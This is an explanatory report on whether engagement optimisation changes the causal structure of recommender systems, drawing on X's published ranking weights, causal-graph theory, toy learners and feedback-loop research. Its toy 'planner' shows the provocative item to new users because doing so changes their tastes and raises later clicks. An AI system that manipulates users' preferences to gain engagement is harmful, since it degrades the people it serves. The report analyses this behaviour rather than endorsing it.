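# Does sustained engagement optimisation change the causal structure of recommender systems?

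## How engagement-driven recommenders work and how causes are drawn

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items (videos, posts, products) for each user. Recommenders fill YouTube's home page, the For You feeds of TikTok and X, and the rows of suggested goods on shopping sites. On the big social platforms, they rely mostly on predictions of what a user will do with an item. The companies tune them to raise engagement metrics, which are measured user actions such as clicks, replies or minutes watched.

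Engagement-driven recommenders are continually tuned through a feedback loop. Recommendations shape what people click on, the clicks become training data, and a model trained on them produces the next recommendations. After enough cycles, the system behaves differently from the one its engineers launched. It may be that only the system's parameters and the data have changed. Or the optimisation may have changed what causes what, so that the system's choices now depend on things they did not depend on before, possibly including how users change in response to what they see. Or the lasting changes may be in the users and the people who make the content. Researchers seldom frame the question this way, and answering it requires a fairly exact description of how the system works and a way of drawing causes.

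### From candidate posts to a feed

A large platform has millions of items and only a moment to fill a screen, so it chooses what to show in stages. The first stage, retrieval, is a fast, rough search that narrows the items to hundreds or thousands of candidates, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts similar to ones the user liked before. For each candidate, a slower, more accurate model then estimates the probability of every action the company cares about, such as the user liking, replying to, sharing or hiding the post.

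To combine those estimates into a single ranking, the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results for each candidate. People at the company, not the model, set the weights according to what the business wants more of. A company that wants conversation, for example, will put a large weight on replies. The system sorts the candidates by their totals, filters out items such as duplicates and posts from blocked accounts (some filtering happens before scoring), and serves the top of the list. It logs what it showed and what the user did. From time to time the company retrains the prediction model on those logs and replaces the old version with the new one. The policy is the overall rule by which the system uses information about a user and the items to choose what to show.

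The logs contain users' responses to the posts that the old policy showed, but none for the many it did not show.

A small ranking, with invented probabilities, shows how much the weights matter. Two posts compete for the top slot in one user's feed. Post A is a friend's holiday photograph, with a 0.20 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. Post B is a provocative claim about cyclists, with a 0.05 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a reply. Let a like carry a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 1:

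- A scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.11
- B scores 0.5 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.03 = 0.055

The photograph wins easily. Now raise the reply weight to 5:

- A scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15
- B scores 0.5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.175

The claim about cyclists now ranks first. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 3.75. B overtakes A once the reply weight is more than 7.5 times the like weight, because A's lead in like probability (0.15) is 7.5 times B's lead in reply probability (0.02). The ranking changed because somebody edited the reply weight, while the user and the model's forecasts stayed the same.

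### X's published ranking code

X is a good real-world example because the company publishes much of its ranking code. It first did so in 2023, when it was still Twitter. It released the code for a rebuilt system in January 2026, with large updates in May and August.

X (2026) describes the rebuilt system in its 15 May release notes. Two components supply candidate posts. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix searches all other posts by converting the user and every post into lists of numbers and picking the posts whose numbers best match the user's. A second Phoenix model then ranks both pools together. This model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model by Elon Musk's company xAI.

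The main input to that model is the user's engagement history (what they liked, replied to and shared). The pipeline also fetches other data, including the accounts and topics the user follows, mutual follows, the IP address and a record of posts already served. It uses some of this for filtering and ad placement rather than scoring. The May notes list fifteen predicted actions, four of them negative ("not interested", block, mute, report). All fifteen are responses to the post being scored, and the list includes no prediction of what the user will want next month.

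The August release went further. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, passes on TechCrunch's estimate that it is 10 to 15 times larger than the one before, and it includes the parameters that weigh the different signals. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists many of them. For the 2023 system there are figures in CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, and, for reports, from helloai, in *X just open sourced its algorithm*. With a repost set at 1, the two sets line up like this:

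| Predicted action | 2023, as first published | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 27 | 5 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 |

The 2023 formula also gave 75 to a reply that the post's author answered. A predicted reply once counted for 54 times as much as a predicted like, and by August 2026 for 10 times as much. Both ratios exceed the example's 7.5, and the cyclists win under either. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that platforms often adjust such weights, and that Twitter had already updated its file once since releasing the code. In the May 2026 code the weights are runtime settings, according to a walk-through by nisalrenuja (2026), so X can change them without redeploying the software.

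*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of past actions. VietTimes' *X hé lộ bí mật thuật toán* applied the correct ratio of two weights (234 divided by 0.5) to counts when it ran a headline to the effect that one report weighs as much as 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their predicted probabilities are tiny, and only a very large weight lets them influence the order.

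The same reading lists about sixty predictions per post, compared with fifteen in the May notes, and describes how scores are adjusted after the predictions are summed. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a third keeps 43.75%. One post by a small account can move up to around slot 15. The system narrows a few thousand posts to fifty and shows the user 35. The weights in this reading match the press reports, but it is the only source for the finer details.

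The biggest change since 2023 is in the inputs. By helloai's count, the old system used hundreds of hand-engineered features, which are quantities that engineers designed and computed for the model. X claims to have eliminated all of them, along with most hand-written rules, so that the transformer determines relevance from the engagement history. That seems a fair description of the prediction model but not of the whole pipeline, where people still pick the weights, the 0.75 and the author penalty.

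It also makes the published code less informative than its size suggests. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment by the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, points out that preferences once readable in the source code are now inside the trained model. X has released a runnable miniature Phoenix, but the August release omits the live model's trained weights, as the anonymous guide *What's missing* notes. An outsider can therefore check which data the pipeline passes to the model, but not what the live model does with them.

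### Three things that change a recommender

A little notation helps here. The score of post *p* for user *u* is

score(*u*, *p*) = Σₐ *w*ₐ · P_θ(*a* | *h*ᵤ, *p*)

where *a* runs over the predicted actions, *w*ₐ is the weight on each, *h*ᵤ is the system's record of the user, and θ stands for the numbers inside the prediction model that training adjusts.

New data about a user changes only *h*ᵤ. If someone likes three pottery videos at lunch, their feed can be full of pottery by the evening without any change to the model. In October 2026, Facebook launched a feature that lets users influence their recommendations directly by typing in what they want to see. ETV Bharat's *Your Algorithm* (2026) reports that recommendations should update within the same session.

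Retraining changes θ, so the same history can give different forecasts. A user's feed may therefore change because of what many other users did, even if that user did nothing new.

Engineers can edit everything else: the weights, the list of actions, the filters, and which data go into *h*ᵤ. For example, *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 X added data on mutual follows (pairs of accounts that follow each other), which had been missing from the algorithm. The May notes, however, already list mutual follows among the data the pipeline fetches. The system probably fetched these data but did not use them in the score.

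Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, explained the edit in a post that Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reproduces. He wrote that the reply predictor had contributed most to people seeing ragebait, since angry replies brought them more of it, so the company boosted the predictor for friends' posts. Bier called this a "15x boost", but according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 for original posts by mutuals, which makes 20, or four times the normal value. Where the two accounts differ, the code is probably more reliable. If the friend with the holiday photograph is a mutual, post A now scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.30 and again ranks above the cyclist post.

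Larger edits replace whole models. In October 2026 Musk described a new ranking model to predict viewing time more accurately and a new retrieval model to find posts that people read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* cautions that the announcement doesn't establish whether all users have the new models yet, or how much weight the models have relative to the older signals.

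Engagement optimisation also influences edits of this kind. Staff at large platforms commonly write several variants of a change, assign users to them at random, and launch whichever variant does best on the chosen metrics. So there are two optimisation processes. Training adjusts θ, and a slower process in the company selects among designs. The slower process can make changes that retraining can't, such as giving the model data that the pipeline didn't previously supply, although a model may reconstruct a fair amount of missing data from what it does get (long reply histories probably reveal who a user's friends are).

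### Causal graphs, mechanisms and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B, called a dependency, means that changing A while holding the other variables fixed can change B. Each variable has a mechanism, a function that determines its value from its direct causes and random noise.

A simple example has three variables. *Interest* is whether a user likes cooking. *Item* is whether the recommender puts a cooking video in the top slot today. *Click* is whether the user clicks on any cooking video today, including one they searched for. There is an arrow from interest to item because the recommender picks videos to suit the user, based on traces of interest in their history. There is an arrow from interest to click because people who like cooking are more likely to click on cooking videos. Suppose there is no arrow from item to click, although one seems obvious.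 Users who like cooking then click on a cooking video on 40% of days and other users on 5%, whatever is in the top slot.

In the logs, half the users are fans, and the policy shows the cooking video to 90% of fans and 10% of the others. Among users who got the video, nine in ten are fans, and the click rate is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 5% = 36.5%. Among users who didn't get it, the rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%. An analyst with only the logs would see that clicks are more than four times as common where the recommender showed the video, and could easily credit the recommender with the difference. But the recommender caused none of it, because fans click at 40% and others at 5% whether or not they are shown the video. Interest affects both who is shown the video and who clicks, so the two are correlated even though showing the video has no effect on clicks.

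To find out whether the top slot affects clicks, an experimenter can intervene, which means setting a variable or replacing a mechanism from outside and observing what follows. Here the experimenter replaces the policy with a coin toss. This removes the arrow from interest to the item shown but leaves the mechanism behind clicks unchanged. Fans now make up half of each group, and both groups click at 22.5%, so the gap disappears. If the top slot had affected clicks, a gap would have remained, and its size would have been the size of the effect.

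Without some outside disturbance, the logs become less useful for estimating causal effects as the policy's recommendations become more deterministic. If the policy showed a cooking video to every cooking fan and to nobody else, there would be no fans who hadn't been shown it to compare with, and statistical methods could not make up for their absence.

Experimenters carry out interventions like this on live platforms. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 field experiment that randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks, which replaced the whole policy for one group. X can also experiment on individual pairs of post and viewer. The August code sorts every pair into one of 100 stable buckets so that engineers can withhold a fixed share of the pairs, though *A Like Is Worth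 0.5* reports that the default share was set to zero.

The same test works on the software itself. X built the Phoenix ranking model so that candidate posts cannot influence one another's scores. If one candidate is swapped for another while the user's history stays fixed, the scores of the remaining posts do not change, so the causal graph has no arrow from one candidate to another's score. The author penalty introduces such a dependency later in the pipeline, because a post's final position depends on what else its author recently published. A dependency can be absent at one stage and present at another, so a claim about dependencies has to name the variable it is about.

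Causal graphs usually have no cycles, so the standard way to draw the feedback loop is to give each variable a date. Today's click enters the log, the log is used to train next week's model, and that model selects next week's item. A second path may run through the user, from today's item to next week's interests. The function behind that path is the user-response mechanism, the way being shown an item changes a user's later tastes and behaviour. Each retraining replaces the old policy with a new function, and it can do so without changing any arrows. This leaves open whether a new function is enough to count as a new structure or whether a new arrow is needed.

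## What would count as a change in causal structure

An invented recommender with only two items, small enough to work out by hand, makes it easier to judge whether a new function amounts to a new structure. All users click the calm item 50% of the time. New users click the provocative item 40% of the time. Each time an unchanged user sees the provocative item, it has probability *h* of changing them permanently. Changed users click it 90% of the time, starting from their next visit. The user-response mechanism is therefore a single number, *h*, and a user's state is whether they have changed yet.

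### Three learners

Three learning systems could run this recommender. They differ in the data they receive and in which clicks count towards their score.

The informed learner receives each user's state. It is myopic, meaning that its training credits it only with the immediate response to each recommendation. For a new user, it compares 0.5 for the calm item with 0.4 for the provocative one and shows the calm item. *h* doesn't appear in that comparison, so its value doesn't affect the choice. For a changed user, it compares 0.5 with 0.9 and shows the provocative item.

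The blind learner is also myopic, but its data leave out the state. At launch, every user sees the provocative item once. Engineers then try both items on a small random sample of users, pool the clicks and retrain. By that point a share *h* of users have changed, so the average click rate on the provocative item is

0.4 × (1 − *h*) + 0.9 × *h* = 0.4 + 0.5*h*

This exceeds 0.5 when *h* is above 0.2. From then on everyone gets the provocative item, including people who joined this morning.

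The planner receives the state and is a long-horizon learner: its training credits it with later responses too, so it can gain by changing the user. This one plans two visits ahead. Showing a new user the calm item twice brings 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 expected clicks. Opening with the provocative item brings 0.4 on the first visit. On the second visit it brings 0.9 if the user has changed, and 0.5 (from the calm item) if not:

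0.4 + 0.9*h* + 0.5(1 − *h*) = 0.9 + 0.4*h*

The total passes 1.0 when *h* is above 0.25.

When *h* is 0.22, the blind learner gives new users the provocative item (0.51 against 0.5) and the planner doesn't (0.988 against 1.0). A learner with nothing to gain from later clicks can therefore start showing people the item that changes them at a lower *h* than a planner does. This order doesn't always hold, since a planner that looks three visits ahead switches to the provocative item at *h* = 0.125.

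### Five kinds of change

The mildest change is new data passing through the same policy, as with the pottery videos at lunch. If a video on another site changes one of the informed learner's users, the learner switches that user's feed from calm to provocative once its record reflects the change. The record can also change when the user hasn't. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of viewing time, which a platform logs as a fact about the user although it depends on what the platform offered them.

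Retraining or an engineer can change the weight of each input. Raising the reply weight from 1 to 5 moved the claim about cyclists above the holiday photograph, but each post's score still depended on the same inputs.

Causal structure can change when an input starts or stops affecting what the system recommends. Deleting the state from the informed learner's data turns it into the blind learner. X added an influence in July 2026, when it let mutual follows affect the score. Routine retraining can also make such a change without an engineer changing the system. Suppose changed users clicked the provocative item only 45% of the time. The informed learner would then show everyone the calm item, so the state would not affect its choice, even though it was in the data. If that rate later rose to 90%, retraining would make the choice depend on the state.

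A policy can also come to depend on the user-response mechanism, here *h*. The test is to change *h*, let the system retrain, and see whether its recommendations change. The informed learner's never do. It responds to whether a user has changed, but not to how likely its recommendations are to change users. The blind learner switches at 0.2 and the planner at 0.25, so both depend on *h*. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) records dependencies of this kind in mechanised causal graphs, which give every mechanism its own node.

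So if engineers delete the user's state, perhaps for privacy reasons, the choice stops depending on that state and starts depending on *h*.

Finally, people can change their behaviour while the software stays the same. *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska, 2021) gives an example from car insurance. An insurer offers discounts to drivers who have taken a driving class. Risk-seeking drivers then start taking the class for the discount, so having taken it is no longer the same evidence about a driver's risk. The insurer's rule hasn't changed, but the mechanism that determines who takes classes has. Similarly, creators who notice that provocative videos do well and stop making calm ones would change the mechanism that determines which videos are available to a recommender.

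The mix of users can shift too, without any individual changing. In one run of a simulation by Pagan and colleagues, no user's interests changed. The platform had 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, one less interested than the other in a particular item. Users left if the system didn't recommend the item to them, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was then larger. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89.

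### A new arrow or a new function

Researchers who study causal models separate these cases fairly consistently. In *iSCAN*, Chen, Bello and colleagues (2023) compare two versions of a small model. One variable has the same single cause in both versions, but the function linking them changes from a damped wave to an S-shaped curve. Another variable has a different cause in each version. Chen and colleagues say the mechanism has shifted in both cases, but they call only the change of cause structural. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish parametric interventions, which change the numerical values in a mechanism, from structural ones, which change the connections in the graph.

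Under a strict reading, a recommender's causal structure changes only when its causal graph gains or loses an arrow. Under a loose reading, it also changes when a variable depends on the same inputs through a new function. Neither paper is about recommenders, so applying the distinction to them is this report's own step.

"Soft intervention" seems to fit retraining, but papers define the term differently. In *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021), a soft intervention changes a variable's distribution and leaves the causal structure intact. Chen and colleagues use the term for interventions that can also remove some or all of a variable's causes. *Regression Identifiability and Edge Interventions in Linear Structural Equation Models* (2022) uses a related term, "edge intervention", for both removing a direct effect and changing its strength.

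There is some sense in counting both the addition or removal of an arrow and a change in its strength as changes in causal structure. An arrow in a causal graph represents any effect, however small. So on the strict reading, cutting an input's weight from 0.001 to zero changes the structure because it removes an arrow, and raising another input's weight from 1 to 27 doesn't, although users would notice only the second change.

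An input with a tiny weight can also change every post's score while changing the position of almost no posts. The input then has a causal arrow to the score but, for practical purposes, none to the feed.

The loose reading has the opposite problem, because practically every retraining changes the function a little. "Optimisation changes the causal structure" is then true of any retrained recommender, which makes the claim uninteresting. Under the strict reading, the claim can at least be false. That reading works best with a statement of how strong the new dependency is.

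### Where the system ends

Both readings assume that someone has already decided what counts as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a thermostat. If someone replaced the heater it controls with a cooler, the thermostat would carry on as before and make a cold room colder. But if its designers had known about the swap, they would have built it differently. The thermostat therefore adapts to the effects of its actions only if its design process is counted as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), where the training process adapts but the finished policy generally doesn't, because it is frozen.

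The planner behaves this way. If it is trained with *h* at 0.5 and then frozen, it keeps opening with the provocative item even after *h* drops to zero, although that item now brings 0.9 expected clicks over two visits instead of 1.0. If it is retrained on the new behaviour, it goes back to the calm item. So the dependency on *h* belongs to the policy and its training together. Anyone who studies only the frozen policy will correctly find that it has no such dependency.

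The timing of an intervention matters for the same reason. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (2026) describes models that assign their mechanisms in a first phase and run with those mechanisms fixed in a second. Intervening on a first-phase variable can affect which mechanisms the model gets, while intervening on a second-phase variable doesn't change them. Training a recommender resembles the first phase, and serving recommendations resembles the second. Whether the drop in *h* looks like a first-phase or a second-phase intervention therefore depends on whether it happens before or after the next retraining.

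If training is part of the system, the policy's parameters are variables, and a fixed learning rule sets their values. Retraining then updates those variables rather than replacing a mechanism, which alters the verdicts on whether the causal structure has changed. The table includes users and creators in the system throughout, but its two middle columns exclude training.

| Change | Strict reading | Loose reading | With training inside |
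|---|---|---|---|
| New data through the same policy | No | No | No |
| New weights on the same inputs | No | Yes | Only if engineers edited them, and only on the loose reading |
| An input starts or stops mattering | Yes | Yes | Only if engineers connected or removed it |
| The policy comes to depend on *h* | No, since the graph has no arrow for it | Only as a new policy | Yes, on both readings |
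| Users or creators change | Only if an arrow appears or disappears | Also if *h* or another response changes | Same as with training outside |

In the third row, retraining can make the informed learner start using the state without adding an arrow. When the causal graph includes training, the choice is a function of both the state and the policy's current parameters. The state affects the choice for some values of those parameters, so the arrow from state to choice was there from the start, even while the choice didn't depend on the state under the values in use.

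The fourth row poses a bigger problem for the claim that optimisation makes a recommender depend on how users change, because none of the three learners acquires that dependency by running for longer. The blind learner and the planner have it from the start, even when *h* is too low for it to affect what they show. Retraining lets the dependency take effect. The informed learner gains it only if somebody changes the data it receives or the clicks that count. Real systems are less clear-cut, because a large model can learn over many rounds to infer a user's state from their history, which would gradually make a blind learner more like the informed one.

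The boundary can extend further to include the company, since engagement also influences which edits its engineers launch. Deleting an input is then another event under fixed rules. As the boundary widens, fewer changes count as structural, from almost every update when it is narrow enough to none when it is wide enough.

The causal structure also depends on how finely we divide the system. If we split the blind learner into a predictor, which estimates click rates, and a chooser, which picks the option with the higher estimate, then *h* affects the chooser only through the predictor. Changing *h* while holding the estimates fixed doesn't change what the chooser does. Kenton and colleagues analyse a standard design with the same split, in which an "actor" picks actions using reward forecasts from a "critic". The critic responds to changes in how the world works, and the actor responds only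 through the critic. They warn that a diagram treating the critic as the only decision-maker looks reasonable but wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence the world.

For a question about sustained optimisation, the most useful system boundary probably includes the policy, the retraining routine and the users, but excludes the engineers. Retraining belongs inside the boundary because the question is about its repeated effect. With the engineers outside, their edits still count as changes, and it remains possible to ask who or what introduced a dependency.

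### The same recommendation for different reasons

When *h* is 0.5, the blind learner compares a pooled average of 0.65 with 0.5, and the planner compares 1.1 with 1.0, so both show a new user the provocative item. Their logs of first visits are identical, with the same item shown and the same 40% click rate, so collecting more of these logs doesn't help distinguish the two.

Logs of second visits would distinguish this planner from the blind learner. With no later visit to plan for, the planner shows the calm item to the half of users who haven't changed, whereas the blind learner shows them the provocative item. A planner that always looks two visits ahead would also keep showing unchanged users the provocative item, so its logs would match the blind learner's on every visit.

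Adding the state to the training data distinguishes the blind learner from the planner. After retraining, the blind learner becomes the informed learner and shows new users the calm item. The planner already had the state, so it keeps showing them the provocative item. An experimenter who doesn't know which system is running can therefore add the state, retrain, and check what the system recommends on first visits. If the recommendation switches to the calm item, the system had favoured the provocative one because it averaged over people who had already changed. If it doesn't switch, credit for later clicks is the better explanation.

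Changing *h* would also work in theory. At *h* = 0.22, the two learners recommend different items. But experimenters can't set the rate at which videos change people, whereas adding a column to the training data is ordinary engineering. It is harder to know what to put in the column, because platforms don't record whether a user has changed. A rough proxy would give the learner only part of that information, so a failure to flip would be much weaker evidence.

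These two learners are also a reason to use the word "depend" carefully. Both policies depend on the user-response mechanism, but cutting off credit for later clicks would fix only the planner.

### A lasting change with the same equations

If *h* is 0.1, then after one showing each, 10% of users have changed, the provocative item averages 0.45, and the blind learner shows everyone the calm item. Then a bug shows every user the provocative item on two more visits. After all three showings, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of users are unchanged, so 27.1% have changed and the provocative item's average is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.271, or about 0.536. At the next retraining, the blind learner switches to the provocative item.

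Nothing goes back to how it was after engineers fix the bug. Each further showing changes more users, which pushes the average up towards 0.9. Even with a steady supply of new users, the switch persists as long as they replace fewer than two in seven users after each showing.

Anyone comparing the platform before and after would find different recommendations and different users, for good. Yet the click probabilities are what they were, *h* is still 0.1, and the learning rule is the same. A lasting change in behaviour is therefore not proof of a structural change. (Someone who leaves training outside the system could reply that the policy itself is a new function, which is true and counts on the loose reading. On the strict reading there is still no change, because "calm for everyone" and "provocative for everyone" both ignore every fact about the user.)

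*Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (Steele, Weinberger and colleagues, 2026) generalises this point to systems that change over time, using the example of a tumour. A treatment that cuts the tumour's volume by 60% on day 10 sets its growth back ten days, and it then regrows along the same curve. The treatment changes the tumour's state but not its growth equations. Lowering the maximum volume that the tissue can support changes a parameter of those equations, so the tumour then follows a curve it could not have followed before.

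According to Steele and colleagues, a push to the state can make the system reach the same resting point sooner, reach it later, or settle at a different resting point that the original equations already allowed. The bug had the third effect. Under the test they propose, a push has no effect on the dynamics if the untouched system, started from some other state and time, would have followed the same course. The blind learner clearly meets this condition, since a platform that launched with 27.1% of its users already changed would have followed the same course without any bug.

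Pagan and colleagues' simulations are similar. In one of them, each recommendation pulls a user's interest towards the recommended content. Users whose interest starts above the midpoint get the item and become more interested, while those who start below it don't get it and lose interest, so the population splits and stays split. The researchers wrote the update rules in advance and kept them fixed throughout.

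A change in *h* could leave the same traces as the bug, since in both cases the platform ends up showing everyone the provocative item. If *h* rose from 0.1 to 0.3, perhaps because creators had become better at provocation, a single showing each would bring the average to 0.55, and the blind learner would switch without any push.

One way to tell them apart is to show the provocative item once each to people who have never seen it, and retrain a separate copy of the learner on their clicks alone. If the bug was the only cause, their clicks will average 0.45 and the copy will pick the calm item. If *h* has risen, their clicks will average 0.55 and the copy will pick the provocative item. The test is weaker on a real platform, because new users have usually spent years on other platforms and some will already have changed.

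## The view that only weights and data change

After the bug, the blind learner's recommendations changed permanently, although every equation was the same as before. One view is that recommender systems in general change this way, with the loop altering numbers such as the model's parameters, the contents of the logs and the hours people watch, while the causal graph stays the same from one retraining to the next. Researchers rarely defend this view explicitly, but they assume it in their models of the loop. The best argument for it is how much those models explain without adding or removing an arrow in the graph.

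### A graph that repeats

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, draw one such graph. At each time step *t* it contains the recommendations *A*ₜ, the ratings *R*ₜ that users give, and Θ̂ₜ, the system's estimate of everyone's tastes. The main chain runs

*A*₁ → *R*₁ → Θ̂₁ → *A*₂ → *R*₂ → Θ̂₂ → *A*₃ → …

Recommending an item makes users more likely to rate it. The system retrains on the ratings and on its record of what it recommended, which gives a new value to Θ̂, its estimate of users' tastes. Θ̂ determines the next recommendations, and the same pattern repeats. Users' true tastes, Θ, are outside this chain but directly affect the ratings at every step.

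The loop biases the estimate much as the cooking fans misled the analyst in the earlier example. Users' true tastes shape their old ratings, and those ratings affect who sees each item, so an item's new ratings come mostly from people who like it.

In this graph, however, the past can influence today's recommendations only through the system's latest estimate. Once an analyst holds that estimate fixed, any remaining variation in the recommendations is random and unrelated to taste. The analyst can therefore correct the bias using the estimate, which the platform has on file, without knowing anyone's true tastes.

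Krauth and colleagues turn this into a training method called causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL). In its basic form, it multiplies each rating's share of the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) by

1 / P(the system shows this item to this user | Θ̂ₜ₋₁)

A rating gets more weight the less likely the system was to collect it.

Suppose half of 100 users are cooking fans, who rate a cooking video 5, and the rest rate it 2, so the true average is 3.5. The system has identified the fans and shows the video to 90% of them and 10% of the others. It collects 45 fives and 5 twos, which average 4.7. Weighting each five by 1/0.9 and each two by 1/0.1 makes the fives and the twos count as 50 ratings each. This returns the average to 3.5, the average a random recommender would have produced.

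Krauth and colleagues call this breaking the feedback loop. CAFL corrects the estimates that the system infers from the loop, but the live system still bases its recommendations on past ratings, so its causal graph has the same arrows as before.

CAFL was tested in two simulated worlds. One reproduces a 2018 set-up by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, and the other takes its users and films from a model fitted to MovieLens 100K, a collection of real film ratings. In each world, one copy of an ordinary rating predictor was trained on the ratings that its own recommendations produced. A second copy was trained in the same way but with CAFL's weights, and a third was trained on ratings of randomly chosen items. Over ten runs, CAFL predicted held-out ratings more accurately than the uncorrected copy in both worlds, although the copy trained on random items was usually more accurate still. In a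 separate benchmark with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the mean squared error was 2.00 without any correction, 1.90 with the best earlier correction and 1.82 with CAFL.

### What CAFL has to assume

The basic version requires that the system could have recommended any set of items to any set of users at any step, but a pipeline like X's gives most posts practically no chance of reaching a given user. Krauth and colleagues relax the requirement for systems that never recommend an item twice. Each user-item pair then needs a chance of being recommended in at least one step, and CAFL fills the gaps with ratings from other steps. To do this, they assume that recommending one item doesn't affect the ratings of others at the same step, and that users respond to an item in the same way at every step.

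The assumption of a constant response rules out any lasting effect of recommendations on tastes. In the two-item recommender, where that assumption is false, the blind learner's engineers tried both items on a random sample, so CAFL would give every click the same weight and change nothing. When *h* is 0.22, the provocative item would still average 0.51, and the learner would still show it to newcomers. CAFL removes the effect of recommendations on which ratings the system collects, but not their effect on the people who give the ratings.

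Krauth and colleagues add that CAFL can accommodate tastes that vary over time if the model takes time as an input, but this is different from letting tastes depend on what each user has seen. In *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, the lead author, Krauth (2022), writes that recommendations affect users' preferences as well as their interactions. Leaving the arrow from recommendations to preferences out of CAFL's graph was therefore probably a simplification that made the method workable, and it is weak evidence that the effect is absent in real life.

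### When retraining settles

Users can respond to a system without any rule changing. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, sets out a theory of this. Krauth and colleagues cite it as a general framework for feedback loops in machine learning.

In this theory, the data come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on θ, the parameters of the deployed model. The parameters and the data can change, but the function D that links them is fixed. Each round of retraining deploys θ, collects data from D(θ), and fits the model that does best on those data. The process has settled when the best-fitting model is the one already deployed.

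Repeated retraining settles on a single stable model, from any starting point, if ε < γ/β, where

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning the furthest they can move for each unit by which the parameters move (the distance between two data distributions is the least average shift that turns one into the other)
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, meaning the slowest rate at which its slope changes as the parameters move, so a high γ pins the best model down firmly
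- β is the smoothness of the loss, meaning the fastest rate at which its slope changes as the data or the parameters change.

If one retraining moves the parameters by 1, the data then move by at most ε, the slope of the loss changes by at most βε, and the best-fitting parameters move by at most βε/γ. If βε/γ is below 1, successive adjustments shrink towards zero.

A recommender with one parameter can show both outcomes. Its parameter, θ, is the number of minutes of cooking videos it predicts an average user will watch each day. The system shows more of these videos when θ is higher, so actual viewing averages 10 + εθ minutes. With a loss of ½(*z* − θ)², where *z* is a user's actual viewing, the slope is θ − *z*, so γ and β are both 1 and the condition becomes ε < 1. The best-fitting θ is the average of the data, so each retraining replaces θ with 10 + εθ.

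If ε is 0.5 and the first guess is 0, successive retrainings set θ to 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and it approaches 20. If ε is 1.2, they set θ to 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and it keeps rising until something outside the model, such as the user going to bed, stops it.

Both platforms have the same two causal arrows, from prediction to viewing and from viewing to the next prediction. The only difference is that one arrow is stronger on the second platform, although an observer might suspect that this platform had gained a new kind of power over its users. A loop that settles can still be harmful. On the first platform, people who would have watched 10 minutes end up watching 20, and the model predicts this perfectly.

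(The guarantee is narrower than the example may suggest. The loss of a large neural network, such as X's transformer, is generally not curved upwards everywhere, so no positive γ exists and the theorem says nothing about whether retraining will settle.)

In this version, users have no memory. Their viewing depends only on the model in use now, whatever they watched before. Suppose instead that 80% of this month's viewing is habit:

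viewing = 0.8 × last month's viewing + 0.2 × (10 + 0.5θ)

The platform retrains monthly and sets θ to last month's viewing, so the formula simplifies to 0.9 × last month's viewing + 2. Starting from 10 minutes, viewing rises to 11, 11.9 and 12.7 over the first three months, and reaches 14.7 after six. The resting point is still 20, but the gap takes more than six months to halve, whereas without memory it halved every month. Researchers running a six-month study would see viewing rise steadily, and could easily mistake a slow change under a fixed rule for a change in the rule. The data now depend on the previous population as well as on the model, but the function that combines the two is still fixed. Memory can also create more than one resting point, as it did for the blind learner's users.

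### Narrower choices under fixed rules

Critics of recommenders often say that they narrow what each person sees, or make everyone's choices alike. Fixed rules can produce both effects.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2022) give a simple argument in *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* for why recommendations narrow. Suppose a user takes only what the system recommends, and the system recommends only kinds of item in the user's recent history. Once that history is all of one kind, it stays that way. For example, suppose the history holds only the last two items, which start as one cooking video and one pottery video. While it holds one of each, the system is equally likely to recommend either kind, so each recommendation has a one in two chance of leaving two of the same kind. The chance that both kinds remain after ten recommendations is 1 in 1,024. The probability of each recommendation for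 a given history is the same throughout. If the user sometimes ignores the recommendations and might then choose any kind of item, a history of one kind can become varied again.

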